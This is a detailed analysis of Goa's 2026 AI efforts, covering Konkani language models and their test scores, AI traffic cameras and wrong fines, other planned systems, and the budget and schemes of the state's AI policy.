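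The draft doesn't mention scripts, but it names the Thomas Stephens Konknni Kendr as a partner on the language model. The Kendr is a Jesuit institute with long experience of Roman-script Konkani, so the developers will at least have expertise in that script.

For many people, though, English may be a bigger obstacle than either script. Naik (2026) argued in *Konkani's unfinished journey* that the government was slow to apply the 1987 law and that much official communication is still in English.

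### Translation systems and language models

A translation system turns a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. Language models can hold a conversation, summarise a document or draft a letter, and many can also translate. The state can build a Konkani chatbot from either.

With a translation system, the chatbot would translate a Konkani question into English, find the answer in English documents and translate it back. This needs less Konkani data, but an error at any step can spoil the answer. If speech recognition and each of the two translations work nine times in ten, the search works 19 times in 20, and the errors are independent, the caller gets a good answer only about 69% of the time. A model that works in Konkani throughout avoids the two translations, but it needs much more training in the language and can still produce a false answer.

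In July 2026, Khaunte pointed out that the department that prepares the official Konkani Gazette uploads notifications in English, and said he wanted farmers to get them in Konkani, according to The Goan's *Goa launches BHASHINI workshop to boost Konkani AI, voice-based citizen services* (2026). A translation system could start translating these notices now, without waiting for a conversational model. A person would need to check each one, because a farmer could miss a subsidy if the software got a deadline or a condition wrong.

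Software also needs agreed Konkani words for official terms. In July a state directorate was preparing Konkani technical vocabulary, partly for administrative use, according to the Government of Goa (2026). If one department's chatbot and another's form used different words for "affidavit", even a fluent answer would confuse people.

### How developers build a Konkani model

Developers building a Konkani model usually start with a model that already handles many languages rather than train one from scratch. They may first train it further on plain Konkani text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it on example questions and good answers. For a voice service, they also need recordings of many speakers, with accurate transcripts.

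Developers increasingly generate their own text in languages where natural text is scarce. The NVIDIA and AI4Bharat researchers used software to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages and released the results, about 2.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For twelve of the languages, software also rewrote translations that failed a quality check and produced Roman-script versions. Konkani got neither, although the researchers plan to add Roman script later. Translated English text can teach a model grammar and general knowledge, but it won't contain much about Goan land records or village councils.

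Fernandes and Patkar's project shows how a small team can adapt a model. They first trained on existing data, mostly Wikipedia editing exercises, but the resulting model wrote poorly formed sentences. They then used Google's Gemini models to generate about 106,000 examples, nearly all in Konkani across the three main scripts. Many were lessons on basics such as food, family, tenses and gender. To save money, they used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers that adjust its output.

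### How well AI handles Konkani

Fernandes and Patkar tested the models on translating 200 Konkani sentences into English. They scored the translations with chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's letters and words match those of a reference translation.

| Open model | Before Konkani training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.6 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2 | 62.5 |
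| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.6 | 14.6 |

Training improved every model except the smallest, which got worse. The best came close to two commercial models that had no special Konkani training, GPT-5.2 (74.0) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.7). This is encouraging for Goa because the state could run an open model of that size on its own servers and keep residents' questions there.

Gemini Flash scored 92.1, which looks too high. Two competent translators rarely choose nearly the same words, so a Gemini model may have helped write the reference translations, or the sentences may have been very simple. The paper describes the test items as human-annotated but doesn't specify how the team produced the English versions. Gemini also generated the training data and graded the models' conversation and writing, so those grades may favour models that write like Gemini. The translation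 scores are more useful for comparing each open model before and after training.

The team also tested conversion between scripts. GPT-5.2 scored 66.5 when it converted Roman script to Devanagari but only 46.7 in the other direction, so a chatbot built on such a model might understand a question in Roman script but reply with odd spelling. The tuned Qwen 14B model scored about 80 when it converted Devanagari to Roman script.

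The Gazette needs translation into Konkani, which is a separate task. The draft names IndicTrans2, which AI4Bharat released in 2023, as a model to learn from. In *Conversational Domain Adaptation of IndicTrans2 across 21 Indic Languages via Experience Replay*, Singh (2026) still called it the strongest open system for translating English into Indian languages. On a general test using a similar letter-matching measure, it scored 49.1 for Konkani, 55.0 for Marathi and 60.0 for Hindi. These scores are only roughly comparable across languages and can't be compared with the Konkani-to-English results.

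Singh trained the system further on everyday speech, which raised its conversational score for Konkani from 69.4 to 75.6. But the Konkani test sentences were short and much like the training data. A blind check in Hindi by people and language models did not confirm that the translations had improved, so a Goan department shouldn't choose a system on such scores alone.

Developers have already begun to replace IndicTrans2 with newer models. For their October 2026 collection, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used Google's Gemma 4 to translate into the twelve main languages and a newer system, indic-translate, for eight others, apparently including Konkani. The central government launched its own model, BharatGen, for 22 Indian languages in June 2025, according to The Navhind Times' *Centre launches AI model for 22 Indian languages* (2025). Goa should test such models, and current commercial ones, on real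 questions from GoaOnline before it pays for much custom training. A few hundred questions, asked aloud and in both scripts by people from different parts of the state, would be enough to find the worst problems.

### From announcement to launch

When Goa launched its AI mission in July 2025, IT director Kabir Shirgaonkar called a Konkani language model a key priority and a way to preserve the state's heritage, according to Editorji. Khaunte has emphasized public services more. The two aims overlap but need different data, since a model won't learn how to explain a pension form from folk songs and old novels.

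The IT department signed its agreement with the translation programme BHASHINI on 23 August 2025. The Government of Goa's announcement, *Goa AI Mission 2027 Sets Roadmap for Citizen-First Digital Transformation* (2025), promised "multilingual AI solutions" but didn't mention Konkani. The Goan reported that more than six months later, participants at a consultation meeting on the policy were still discussing the "possibility" of a Konkani model. Khaunte then told the assembly on 13 March that the partnership would develop one. The agreement may have been a general one that the two sides later applied to Konkani.

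On 17 July 2026 BHASHINI and the state held a workshop in Panaji, where Khaunte described the planned model as conversational. BHASHINI's staff demonstrated translation, speech recognition, text-to-speech and script conversion, all of which departments can connect to their own websites, according to Prokerala's *MeitY partners Goa to advance language-first digital public infrastructure* (2026). A separate session on Konkani covered how to expand the datasets and improve the models.

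BHASHINI launched a Konkani language model three months later, at the Goa AI Tech Conclave on 22 and 23 October. The model is meant to help AI systems understand and produce Konkani in text and speech, according to The Navhind Times' *Konkani language model launched at Goa AI Tech Conclave* (2026). The launch came well ahead of the draft's schedule, which calls for the model to enter government services between April 2027 and March 2028.

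The model is available on the BHASHINI app, but it doesn't appear to have a public download or any published test scores. The draft promised an open-source release, which would let Goan start-ups and universities run the model themselves and check it for weaknesses, which they can't do with the app alone.

The model also still needs data. Patnaik (2026) reports in *State launches 'Data Daan' drive to refine Konkani AI model* that by 1 December the state had begun a pilot drive called Data Daan ("data donation"). The state is asking Konkani speakers, language experts and cultural organisations to contribute material and check each other's contributions. This is a good way to collect dialects that rarely appear in print, but volunteers may come mostly from towns and literary groups. The organisers should record each contributor's dialect and script to see who is missing.

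Voice recordings need particular care because they can identify speakers, and the draft bars the state from using Goans' biometric data to train generative AI without explicit consent. Before agreeing to donate a recording, people should also know that the state can delete it but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model, or recall a model that others have downloaded.

### Is Goa the only state with such a programme?

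An annexure to the draft describes Goa as the "only state with a dedicated, mandated regional language AI programme", but the same row of the table lists a Telugu model in Telangana, Odia language projects in Odisha and a Tamil model in Tamil Nadu. The claim therefore depends on the words "dedicated" and "mandated", which the draft doesn't define. If "mandated" means that a state policy requires the work, the drafters would have to show that the other states' policies don't. If it means that a law requires the work, Goa doesn't qualify either.

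Besides partnering with Goa, the BHASHINI programme has signed agreements with Madhya Pradesh and a company under Assam's government, according to Indian Infrastructure's *DIBD and Assam Innovation and Startup Foundation ink pact* (2026).

Another, narrower claim in the annexure is that Goa is the only state with a mandate for a Konkani model. That is probably true, but no other state has Konkani as its official language. Goa could make a stronger case by releasing the model openly with support for all three main scripts, because Konkani speakers in Karnataka, Maharashtra and Kerala could then use it too.

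## Traffic cameras and other AI systems in 2026

The chatbot on GoaOnline gives people information, but another AI system already running in Goa can fine them. On 1 August 2026, almost three months before the government unveiled its AI policy, the state formally began sending e-challans (electronic notices of traffic fines) for offences that AI cameras detect. Other parts of the government were also installing, buying or promising AI:

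| System | Status | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junction traffic cameras | Running | 26 locations, 29 more planned |
| Border vehicle checks | Running in part | One checkpost working in early 2026, another suspended |
| Tourism platform | Tendered | Request for proposals in July |
| Goa Medical College services | Announced | Promised "soon" in November |

### Three years of false starts

Goa first tried AI traffic control in March 2023 at Merces, a busy junction near Panaji. Bengaluru-based Beltech AI used 16 cameras there and offered to pay all the capital and running costs, according to a press release published by Goemkarponn. The system failed soon after launch and stood idle for nearly three years. *AI traffic surveillance hits early technical glitches* (The Goan, 2026) reported that the government then brought Beltech back and turned down a proposal from Panaji's smart-city company.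 The Public Works Department now runs the project as a public-private partnership and plans to cover 92 locations.

The state missed target dates in February, June and early July. Transport minister Mauvin Godinho blamed the last delay on the need for more public awareness, according to The Goan's *AI traffic enforcement hits another roadblock* (2026). The cameras went live on 15 July. That day, they detected 23,255 violations and the state fined 17 motorists, according to The Goan's *AI traffic surveillance flags 35K violations in 48 hours* (2026). The transport department soon paused the fines until the whole system was automated, Pudhari News reported. It resumed them on 1 August after "repeated extensions to its trial phase", according to The Navhind Times' *AI traffic management system begins issuing e-challans* (2026).

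Prudent Media's *AI Traffic Cameras Go Live in Goa from Tomorrow* counts 26 cameras, but most reports count 26 locations. Merces alone had 16 cameras in 2023, so the total number of cameras is probably much higher than 26.

### How a detection becomes a fine

If a woman rides her scooter through Merces without a helmet, a camera films her, and software trained on labelled images detects the scooter and checks whether she is wearing a helmet. Number-plate software then reads her registration number, and the system looks it up in VAHAN, the central government's vehicle database, to check her documents. If her insurance has also expired, both offences go on the same e-challan, according to The Goan's *Smart challans coming; 9 road violations to be auto-detected in Phase-1* (2026).

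She should get a text message within three days and a paper copy within 15, with a photo or video as evidence. She then has 45 days to pay or to contest the fine on an online portal. It is unclear who decides a contested case and how long that takes.

The first phase covers speeding, phone use, missing helmets and seat belts, dangerous overtaking, wrong-side driving, illegal parking, overloaded two-wheelers, passengers in goods vehicles, unauthorised number plates, and failure to give way to ambulances and fire engines. According to The Goan (2026), Godinho also included jumping traffic signals.

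Some of these traffic offences are much easier to judge from a camera than others. A single frame can show that a rider has no helmet, but whether a driver could have made way for an ambulance depends on the surrounding traffic. Failing to make way carries a ₹10,000 fine, ten times the fine for riding without a helmet, so it has the strongest case for a human check.

It is also unclear whether anyone checks the evidence before a notice goes out. The Goan reported that processing is automatic and that e-challans go directly to drivers' phones. According to Goemkarponn, Godinho presented the removal of "manual interference" as an advantage. His argument holds for roadside checks, where an officer can let a friend go, but a reviewer who sees only the image and has to record a reason has much less room for favours.

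By the start of September, the state's AI camera system had detected 10,41,958 traffic violations (about 1.04 million), but the state had issued only 5,684 e-challans and 81 notices, according to The Navhind Times' *State’s AI camera system detects over 10.41 lakh traffic violations* (2026). That is one e-challan for about every 183 detections. Much of the gap must come from the trial, when the cameras recorded offences but the state did not penalise them. Officers may also have rejected weak cases, or the department may have ignored whole categories of offence.

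The department could settle this by publishing how many detections it rejected and why. If the state had issued a notice for every detection and only 1% of the detections were wrong, about 10,400 notices would have been mistaken, nearly twice the number of e-challans it issued.

Two officers could check every fine at the current volume. The state issued about 2,500 e-challans in the first nine days of August, according to Pudhari News' *गोव्यात AI कॅमेऱ्यांचा दणका!*. At two minutes each, checking them would take a little over nine hours of work a day. On the trial's busiest reported day, with nearly 52,000 detections, the same check would have needed more than 200 officers. If the state enforces at that scale, it would have to start with fewer offences or better software.

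### Wrong notices and missing records

The best-documented errors come from vehicle records, and better cameras would not prevent them. During tests, the junction system produced fines for new vehicles without pollution certificates, although a new vehicle doesn't need one for its first year. Owners who got their first certificate slightly late also got fines for the exempt year. In June an unnamed source said testing and certification were complete, according to The Goan's *Goa gears up for high-tech blitz on traffic violations* (2026). No error rate appears to be public.

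The Goa Vehicle Authentication system (GoVA), which checks the documents of vehicles entering and leaving the state, had a similar problem. Some motorists received penalty notices even after the system had cleared them, according to The Navhind Times' *AI vehicle checking system faces flak over challan errors*. Many of these motorists came from Karnataka, Maharashtra and Telangana, whose pollution records were not fully connected to the government's VAHAN database. This gap could cost a visitor ₹10,000, the fine for a missing pollution certificate.

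Vehicles that needed a manual check caused queues at the Polem checkpost, and the state suspended the system there after protests. Only the Mollem checkpost was still using it at the time of the report. Owners could get a wrong fine cancelled by sending documents through WhatsApp or email, but they had only seven days to correct a discrepancy or pay. A safer rule would be to treat a missing record as a reason to check, not as proof of an offence.

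GoVA also had trouble reading slanted or non-standard plates. A misread plate is worse than a missing certificate, because the fine can go to someone who was never there. Comparing the vehicle's make and colour with the registration record before sending a notice would catch many of these errors.

Info Tech Corporation of Goa's *GoVA Goa Vehicle Authentication System* lists the corporation as the police's partner on the project. The draft AI policy would rely on the same corporation to put safety conditions into government tenders, so the corporation could end up enforcing those conditions on a system it helped to buy.

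The switch to text messages has also helped criminals. In July, police warned of fake e-challan messages designed to compromise phones and steal banking details, according to The Navhind Times' *Fraudsters exploiting AI e-challan rollout to spread malware* (2026). For a driver who gets a notice, opening the official portal separately is safer than tapping a link.

The legality of older fines is also in question. The Goan's *Traffic fines controversy* (2026) reported from official records that traffic police had collected about ₹3.24 crore with the help of devices such as speed guns before the state obtained the required accuracy certificates on 20 February 2026. Officials reportedly argued that the central framework for automated enforcement covers 132 large cities, none of them in Goa. That defence is awkward for the state because fines from the new cameras also depend on central law. Publishing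 the certificate for each type of camera would answer the simplest challenge, that the device is not accurate enough to use.

### Complaints and the government's answers

Before the fines began, Vijai Sardesai, the assembly member for Fatorda, asked for an awareness drive. The operator had compared its AI to a newborn baby that needed five or six months to learn the traffic, and Sardesai argued that motorists deserved time to adjust too, according to The Goan's *AI agency, Traffic cell awareness drive sought before challans issued* (2026).

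Other objections were about where the equipment went. Residents of Navelim opposed a camera opposite their church because they feared congestion, according to Herald Goa's *Navelim Residents Oppose AI Camera Near Church, Raise Traffic Congestion Concerns* (2026). One resident asked why the area had three AI cameras so close together, The Goan (2026) reported. Some of the wider scepticism arose because many of Goa's earlier CCTV cameras stopped working, according to The Goan (2026).

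The government was mostly lenient in response. It gave motorists a month to renew lapsed insurance, and transport director Arvind Kutkar said the aim was to get people to follow the rules, not to issue fines. On 11 August, ten days after the formal launch, Godinho still called the system "a sort of trial", according to The Goan's *AI camera rollout still on 'trial'* (2026). "They are our people and we have to understand their sentiments," he said.

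A lenient start is reasonable for a new system, but leaving the leniency unexplained is unfair to the people who are fined. The 17 motorists fined on 15 July had no way of knowing why the state picked them out of more than 23,000 detections. The department could be just as lenient, and fairer, if it announced which offences it will fine and from what date.

Godinho expects the cameras to cover all of Goa by January 2027, according to The Navhind Times' *‘AI traffic system to cover entire Goa by Jan 2027’* (2026). The next phase would add 29 locations, bringing the total to 55, compared with 92 in the project plan.

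### Who pays for the cameras

The total cost doesn't appear to be public. The minister then in charge of public works confirmed in The Goan's *Raw deal?* that Beltech AI was to keep 70% of the fines and the state 30% under the 2023 arrangement. It is unclear whether the current contract has the same terms.

The split matters because a company paid from fines earns more when its software flags more people, including innocent ones, and loses money when a minister is lenient. If all 5,684 e-challans were for ₹1,000 and every driver paid, a 70% share would be about ₹40 lakh (4 million rupees). *The brutal maths which fumbled goa government*, on the local blog 99goa, put the cost of the Merces system alone at the same figure. A blog is a weak source for a contract price, but the comparison suggests that Beltech AI could soon press for stricter enforcement if it still depends on fines. A fixed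 fee, with deductions for wrong notices, would give it a better incentive.

### The road-safety case

Goa has good reason to want better traffic enforcement. The Government of Goa's *Road Accident Statistics for August 2025* (2025) recorded 166 accidents that month, with nine people killed and 20 seriously injured. On 16 July 2026, the day after the cameras went live, the Supreme Court's road safety committee urged Goa to use more AI and analyse its accident data better. The committee said Goa could become the first Indian state with no road deaths, according to The Navhind Times' *‘Adopt AI, data tools to cut road deaths in Goa’* (2026). Its chairman, retired judge Abhay Manohar Sapre, also wanted faster emergency response.

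Officials already say the cameras have improved driving, but their main comparison is flawed. The Goan's *AI traffic surveillance sees gradual rise in challans, violations below trial-phase levels* (2026) reported 23, 116 and 224 cases on the first three days of August, compared with nearly 52,000 on one day in June. The August figures appear to count e-challans, while the June figure counts everything the cameras detected. Godinho made the same comparison when he said violations had fallen from thousands to "a few hundred, which means people are following the rules".

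A fairer comparison is between the nearly 52,000 detections on one day in June and the 23,255 on 15 July. Some of the fall may reflect fewer violations, but the figures cover only two days, and engineers were still adjusting the software, so part of it could reflect fewer false alarms.

The AI cameras also produced few challans compared with ordinary policing. Goa issued 8,921 challans in August 2025, before the system existed, more than the cameras produced from their launch to the start of September 2026. A simpler system seems to have led to more fines per site. Pudhari News reported that speed cameras and traffic police on the Porvorim flyover led to fines for 580 drivers in ten days. Fines are a poor measure of safety, but these figures make it hard to credit the AI cameras with a sudden change across the state.

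Deaths and serious injuries are the right outcome to measure, though any effect will take time to show. Nine people died in August 2025, and a monthly count that small can rise or fall by several through chance alone. Because the rollout is phased, the state could compare injuries at the first 26 locations with injuries at the 29 not yet covered, over the same months and the year before. This would provide much stronger evidence than the Government of Goa's draft AI policy, which cites a "reported decline in road accidents" for its model in Uttar Pradesh but gives no number.

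### What the draft would require of the cameras

The traffic cameras fit the draft's high-risk tier, which includes "AI-assisted law enforcement tools". The same system also adjusts signal timings, a use that would probably be medium-risk on its own. The stricter tier should apply to the whole system because the fines can harm drivers.

The transport department would then have to meet the draft's four conditions, including an approved AI Impact Assessment and a Human Oversight Plan. None of the required documents appears to be public for the junction cameras or GoVA. The departments broke no rule by starting without them, because the draft was not in force. The transport department still missed an opportunity, since the IT department published the draft three months before the fines began and the launch was postponed for much of that time.

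The draft specifically requires automated traffic enforcement to have a Human Oversight Plan and a route for complaints. The online portal partly provides the complaints route, but the government seems to be moving away from human oversight. In July it paused fines until the system was fully automated. The draft forbids any adverse decision based on AI alone, and a fine is plainly an adverse decision, so an officer would have to review each fine before it was issued. Letting drivers contest fines afterwards would not be enough, because many people will pay ₹1,000 to avoid the trouble.

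### The tourism platform

In July 2026 the tourism department invited proposals for a "sovereign" AI tourism platform to give visitors personalised services. The winning bidder would design, finance, build and run it as a public-private partnership, according to The Navhind Times' *Goa tourism to get AI boost* (2026). The project also includes two 45-metre passenger vessels for about 200 people each, with holographic storytelling and Goan food.

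Combining software and ships in one tender is a strange choice because few companies are good at both. A small Goan software firm could hardly finance a cruise vessel, although the draft AI policy is supposed to help such firms win government work. Separate tenders for the software and the ships would probably attract better bids.

It is unclear who would hold the visitors' data. The word "sovereign" suggests that it would stay under Indian or state control, but a private operator that pays for the platform will want to earn money from the data. The contract should therefore give the state ownership of the data, limit how the operator uses it and require the operator to return or delete it when the contract ends. Under the draft, a supplier would also have to disclose any processing abroad, and the IT department would need notice and a risk assessment before it began.

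The draft's broad wording on synthetic media could put the boat's talking holograms of historical figures in the high-risk tier, although few people would consider them as risky as a system that issues fines.

### AI at Goa Medical College

The health plans are the least developed. On 23 November 2026, Pudhari News reported health minister Vishwajit Rane's announcement that AI-based treatment services would soon start at Goa Medical College, the state's main public hospital. He doesn't appear to have named a supplier or published a budget or impact assessment with the announcement.

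"AI-based treatment" could mean anything from software that reads X-rays to an appointment system, which carry very different risks. The draft would treat the X-ray software as high-risk, but probably not the appointment system. The draft's plans for the college covered only drug stocks, so the announcement may go further than the drafters intended. Before buying a system, the college should test it on its own past cases, including patients from rural clinics, whose scans and records may be poorer than those used to train the software.

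## The policy unveiled in October 2026

Rane made his announcement three days after the state cabinet approved the Goa AI Policy 2026 and a month after the government first presented the policy in public. The published details mostly cover money, training and business support, with little about how departments would use AI or which rules they would have to follow.

### From the launch to the cabinet

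The government unveiled the policy on 22 October, the first day of the two-day Goa AI Tech Conclave. Tarun Bharat reported that Khaunte had said people from across India were registering for the event. The timing let the state show the policy and BHASHINI's new Konkani model to the same audience.

The cabinet formally approved the policy on 20 November, 29 days after its launch, along with five schemes to carry it out. The source is Business Standard's *Goa Cabinet approves Goa AI Policy 2026 and five flagship schemes* (2026), a paid press release in which the newspaper's journalists had no part. No independent report of the approval appears to be public.

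The release is still good evidence that the approval happened, because a department is unlikely to invent a cabinet decision and attribute remarks about it to the chief minister. It is much weaker evidence for Khaunte's claim in it that the government had "delivered real schemes on the ground", because the cabinet had approved those schemes that day.

In March, Khaunte promised to notify the policy within 100 days, ThePrint reported. The cabinet approved it on day 252, and notification is a separate, later step. In May, the state government's online list of policies showed only the draft. Neither a final text nor a notification appears to be available online in early December, though the state may have published one in its official gazette without announcing it. It is also unclear whether the cabinet approved the same text that the government unveiled in October.

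The draft policy requires an action plan, with targets and a budget for each programme, within six months of notification, so the date of notification affects who will set them. If the government had notified the policy on the day of the cabinet meeting, the plan would be due on 20 May 2027, after the state election, and the next government would probably decide its contents.

### What survived from the draft

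Until the final text appears, the only way to compare it with the Government of Goa's draft is through Business Standard's report on the launch and the November press release. They confirm most of the training and business programmes:

| Subject | Draft | October policy and November schemes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total outlay | No figure | About ₹250 crore over three years | New |
| People certified in AI | 50,000 by 2030 | 50,000 by 2030 | Kept |
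| Quota for certificates | At least 20% women and youth | At least 25% women, and 30% people under 30 | Changed |
| AI labs | 50 government schools | Up to 50 government schools | Kept, with softer wording |
| AI teaching in schools | Compulsory in Classes VI–XII by 2027–28 | Phased introduction from 2027–28 | Date kept, compulsion unknown |
| Teacher training | 500 teachers by 2027 | 500 teachers | Number kept, date unknown |
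| Small firms | 200 a year, with a subsidy of up to ₹10 lakh each | 200 a year, with advice and "outcome-linked" help | Number kept, subsidy unknown |
| Shared computing | About 100 GPUs | About 100 GPUs, with up to 10% reserved for public-sector uses | Kept, reservation new |
| Konkani language model | Open-source release | "Develop and release" | Kept, licence unknown |
| Uses of AI in public services | About thirty | None listed | Unknown |
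| Risk tiers and impact assessments | Required | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Advisory council and Goa AI Authority | Planned | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Deepfake support desk | Planned | Not mentioned | Unknown |

The new quota improves on the draft, which set one minimum for "women and youth" together, so a course full of young men could have met it. The October policy sets separate minimums, which work out at 12,500 women and 15,000 people under 30, and a young woman presumably counts towards both. The minimum for women is still low, at a quarter of the places when women are half the population. The minimum for young people may have no effect, since much of the training is for students.

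It is not known whether the policy kept the draft's risk tiers, but there is reason to think it did. The draft listed its "risk-tiered regulatory model" among the things that set Goa apart from other states, so dropping it would have been odd, and a press release about spending would have little reason to mention the tiers even if the policy kept them. The November release places Goa "at the forefront of ethical AI", but that phrase would fit a policy with no enforceable safeguards.

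The budget is a stronger reason for concern. The draft had separate budget lines for the Goa AI Authority's staff, for audits and impact assessments, and for the response to deepfakes. The cabinet allocated 60% of the outlay to skills, 20% to start-ups and 20% to infrastructure. This leaves no separate share for that work, and none of the five schemes explicitly includes it.

Money for audits and assessments could still come from the IT department's ordinary budget, or from the infrastructure scheme, which includes a sandbox for testing AI systems. But an audit without its own funding is easy to postpone, especially when a minister has promised visible results in classrooms. Setting aside 2% of the outlay would provide ₹5 crore for this work over three years.

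### How the ₹250 crore divides

The outlay covers three financial years, starting with 2026–27, and ₹50 crore of it is for the first year. Khaunte said in November that the state would allocate ₹10 crore for the next quarter. If the cabinet's percentages apply equally to each period, the money divides like this:

| Share | Schemes | Three years | First year | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | AI skills; Konkani AI and research | ₹150 crore | ₹30 crore | ₹6 crore |
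| 20% | Small firms; start-ups | ₹50 crore | ₹10 crore | ₹2 crore |
| 20% | Computing and shared infrastructure | ₹50 crore | ₹10 crore | ₹2 crore |
| 100% | Total | ₹250 crore | ₹50 crore | ₹10 crore |

The first-year figure of ₹50 crore is hard to reconcile with the quarterly figure of ₹10 crore. India's financial year ends on 31 March, so it was more than half over at the launch, and only 131 days remained after the cabinet meeting. If the state spends only ₹10 crore by then, it will fall ₹40 crore short. Khaunte may have been counting only new money, excluding sums the department had already committed, or the ₹50 crore may be for the policy's first twelve months.

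The original plan leaves ₹200 crore for the second and third years, or ₹100 crore a year. That is double the first year's budget, a reasonable increase for programmes that need time to hire trainers and equip labs. If the state spends only ₹10 crore by March, it would have to spend ₹240 crore over the next eight quarters, or ₹30 crore a quarter. The department would need to triple its rate of spending immediately.

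The ₹250 crore is a three-year plan that future budgets have to confirm, although Khaunte described all of it as "allocated" under an Innovation Fund. A state assembly votes on spending one year at a time, and money that a department has not spent by 31 March normally lapses. The plan averages ₹83 crore a year, around 0.3% of Goa's 2025–26 budget of about ₹28,000 crore.

### What public services would get

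The published figures don't give a share for public services. The only explicit reservation is "up to 10%" of computing power for "sensitive/priority public-sector use cases", or about ten of the 100 GPUs. Even if the state spent the entire infrastructure share on computing, that tenth would be worth ₹5 crore, or 2% of the outlay. Because 10% is a maximum, the state could give departments less.

Ten GPUs could probably run a chatbot for a state of Goa's size, but not the planned beach monitoring. The state can afford more. If a GPU costs ₹100 an hour to rent, running 100 of them day and night would cost about ₹8.8 crore a year, roughly half the infrastructure share's yearly average. The November scheme also lets the state buy an equivalent number of GPU-hours through partners instead of keeping a fixed set of machines, which suits uneven demand.

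The real share for public services is probably higher than 2%. The Konkani model should help people use government websites, and lessons in government schools are a public service too. Start-ups may also use money from their own scheme to build tools for departments.

For most of the systems in the draft, though, departments would have to rely on their own budgets or on central schemes. A department that pays for a tool has a reason to check that it is useful. But the spending would be scattered across dozens of budgets, so nobody could add up what Goa spends on AI in public services unless the IT department published a list.

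The November release also doesn't mention training for the government staff who would operate these systems, though it does mention students, teachers, small firms and "young innovators". Under the draft, every government officer would take a national AI course, and procurement officers would get separate training. If the final policy dropped those plans, Goa would teach schoolchildren about AI before it trained the officials who have to review AI decisions.

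### Fifty thousand certificates

The skills programme gets the most money and has the most ambitious target. It aims to certify 50,000 people, about one in 29 of Goa's residents at the 2011 census. If the state starts in January 2027 and has until the end of 2030, it must certify 12,500 people a year.

Khaunte said that the "vision of 50,000 graduates by 2030 is rapidly becoming a reality", but the release does not give the number of people certified so far. He also used the word "graduates", while Business Standard wrote "AI-certified persons" and the draft used "professionals". The difference affects the cost, because a semester of AI for a university graduate and an afternoon's certificate for a shopkeeper are very different courses.

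The ₹150 crore skills share has to cover school labs, teacher training, the Konkani model and research as well as training for 50,000 people. If all of it went to training those people, it would come to ₹30,000 each, which could pay for a decent short course, so the actual amount for each learner will be much smaller. The money also runs out in March 2029, up to 21 months before the target date.

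The published accounts don't define a certificate. YUVA AI for All, the national course that the draft proposed for every officer, lasts about four and a half hours. If the state counted this course, Goa could reach 50,000 certificates with little training and without producing many people who can build or check an AI system. The course may still be enough to teach a clerk not to paste medical records into a public chatbot. The state should report short and long courses separately.

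The policy's effect on jobs is also uncertain. Goa has about 350 small and medium-sized IT companies, so 50,000 certificates would amount to more than 140 per company. Most people who earn one will have to use it in a hotel, shop or office, or leave the state. The draft promised yearly targets for AI jobs, but none appear in either account of the final policy.

### Labs and lessons in schools

AI teaching is due to begin in the 2027–28 school year. The draft would have made it compulsory for seven year groups at once, while the November scheme describes a "phased introduction". Phasing is the better plan, since the state aims to train 500 teachers and can learn from a first group of schools before it prints textbooks for all of them.

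The plan for labs in "up to 50" government schools is less convincing because it would leave out most secondary pupils in Goa, who attend private schools that the state funds. The limit is defensible for a first round, since it directs equipment to children whose families are less likely to own a computer, but the state would need a different way to reach the pupils in private schools.

The draft also required all AI labs, "including school, college, and CoE labs" (CoE means centre of excellence), to work towards projects that industry adopts. A lab that failed to produce a minimum number of "corporate-adopted outputs" each year would face a review and could lose resources. That test is sensible for a research centre but not for a class of 13-year-olds, because a school could pass it only by letting a few gifted pupils take over the machines. Nothing published shows whether the requirement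 remains in the policy.

The draft also contradicted itself by proposing a network of 100 "industry experts" as AI coaches but drawing them from the 500 trained teachers. The November scheme keeps a "100-expert AI Coach Network" without specifying where the experts will come from. People who work in industry would add something the teachers can't, but if the coaches are the same teachers under a second title, the state will count them twice.

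### Help for small firms

The policy offers small firms a free AI-readiness assessment, subsidised advice, mentoring and guidance on data protection. Business Standard's launch report says the policy will help "up to 600" firms, while the press release aims for "at least 200" a year. Over three years, these targets are consistent only if the policy helps exactly 600 firms.

The offer looks well suited to a guesthouse or a fish exporter that doesn't know what to buy. A consultant might find that a family hotel loses bookings because nobody answers messages at night, and that an ordinary booking tool without AI would fix this. Whether consultants recommend such a tool depends on how the state pays them, since payment for each AI project started would encourage them to recommend AI.

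The draft offered firms money as well as advice. A firm that completed the free first stage could get back 25% of its capital costs, up to ₹10 lakh, once officials approved its plan for using the AI. The firm would have to report after six and twelve months, and the state could recover part of the money if the firm never used the system.

That subsidy doesn't fit the new budget. If 200 firms a year each received the full ₹10 lakh, it would cost ₹20 crore a year, or 40% of the first year's ₹50 crore. The cabinet allocated only 20% to small firms and start-ups combined, which is ₹10 crore in the first year. Over three years, the full subsidy would cost ₹60 crore, while the two groups' combined allocation is ₹50 crore.

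The actual cost would be lower, because a firm has to invest ₹40 lakh to reach the cap, and few guesthouses will. If firms invested ₹8 lakh on average, the subsidy would be ₹2 lakh a firm and ₹4 crore a year. That would be affordable, but it would take two-fifths of a share that also has to support start-ups.

The November release promises "outcome-linked AI deployment assistance", which could be the same subsidy under another name or a smaller subsidy. Firms need to know which before they order equipment. The draft used two names, Udyam AI and AI Disha, for what looks like a single programme. The release probably settles this by describing the scheme as "consolidating" support under the name Udyam AI.

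### Local problems as work for start-ups

Hindustan Times presented the policy as a way to turn local problems into opportunities for start-ups. The November scheme includes the first step, "Government challenge statements", in which a department describes a problem and invites companies to solve it. The scheme also provides for hackathons, help with prototypes, and a Goa AI Lab where start-ups can work. Business Standard also reports fast-track registration for AI companies.

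Under the draft, each year's round would start from a real problem in a department, such as grading fish at a landing centre. Start-ups would compete at a hackathon with a total prize pool of ₹10 lakh, and the best would run a funded pilot. The state would publish the results and buy the tools that worked through a faster purchasing route. That route could help new companies a great deal, because ordinary tenders often require years of turnover that they can't show.

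The plan is most likely to fail between the pilot and the contract. The AI outlay would fund pilots, but the department would have to pay for full use from its own budget. A start-up might finish a successful pilot in June and then wait until the following April for the department to get the funds. A large supplier can survive ten months without payment more easily than a company with four employees. A department should have to reserve the money for full use before it sets the challenge, with the right to cancel if the pilot fails.

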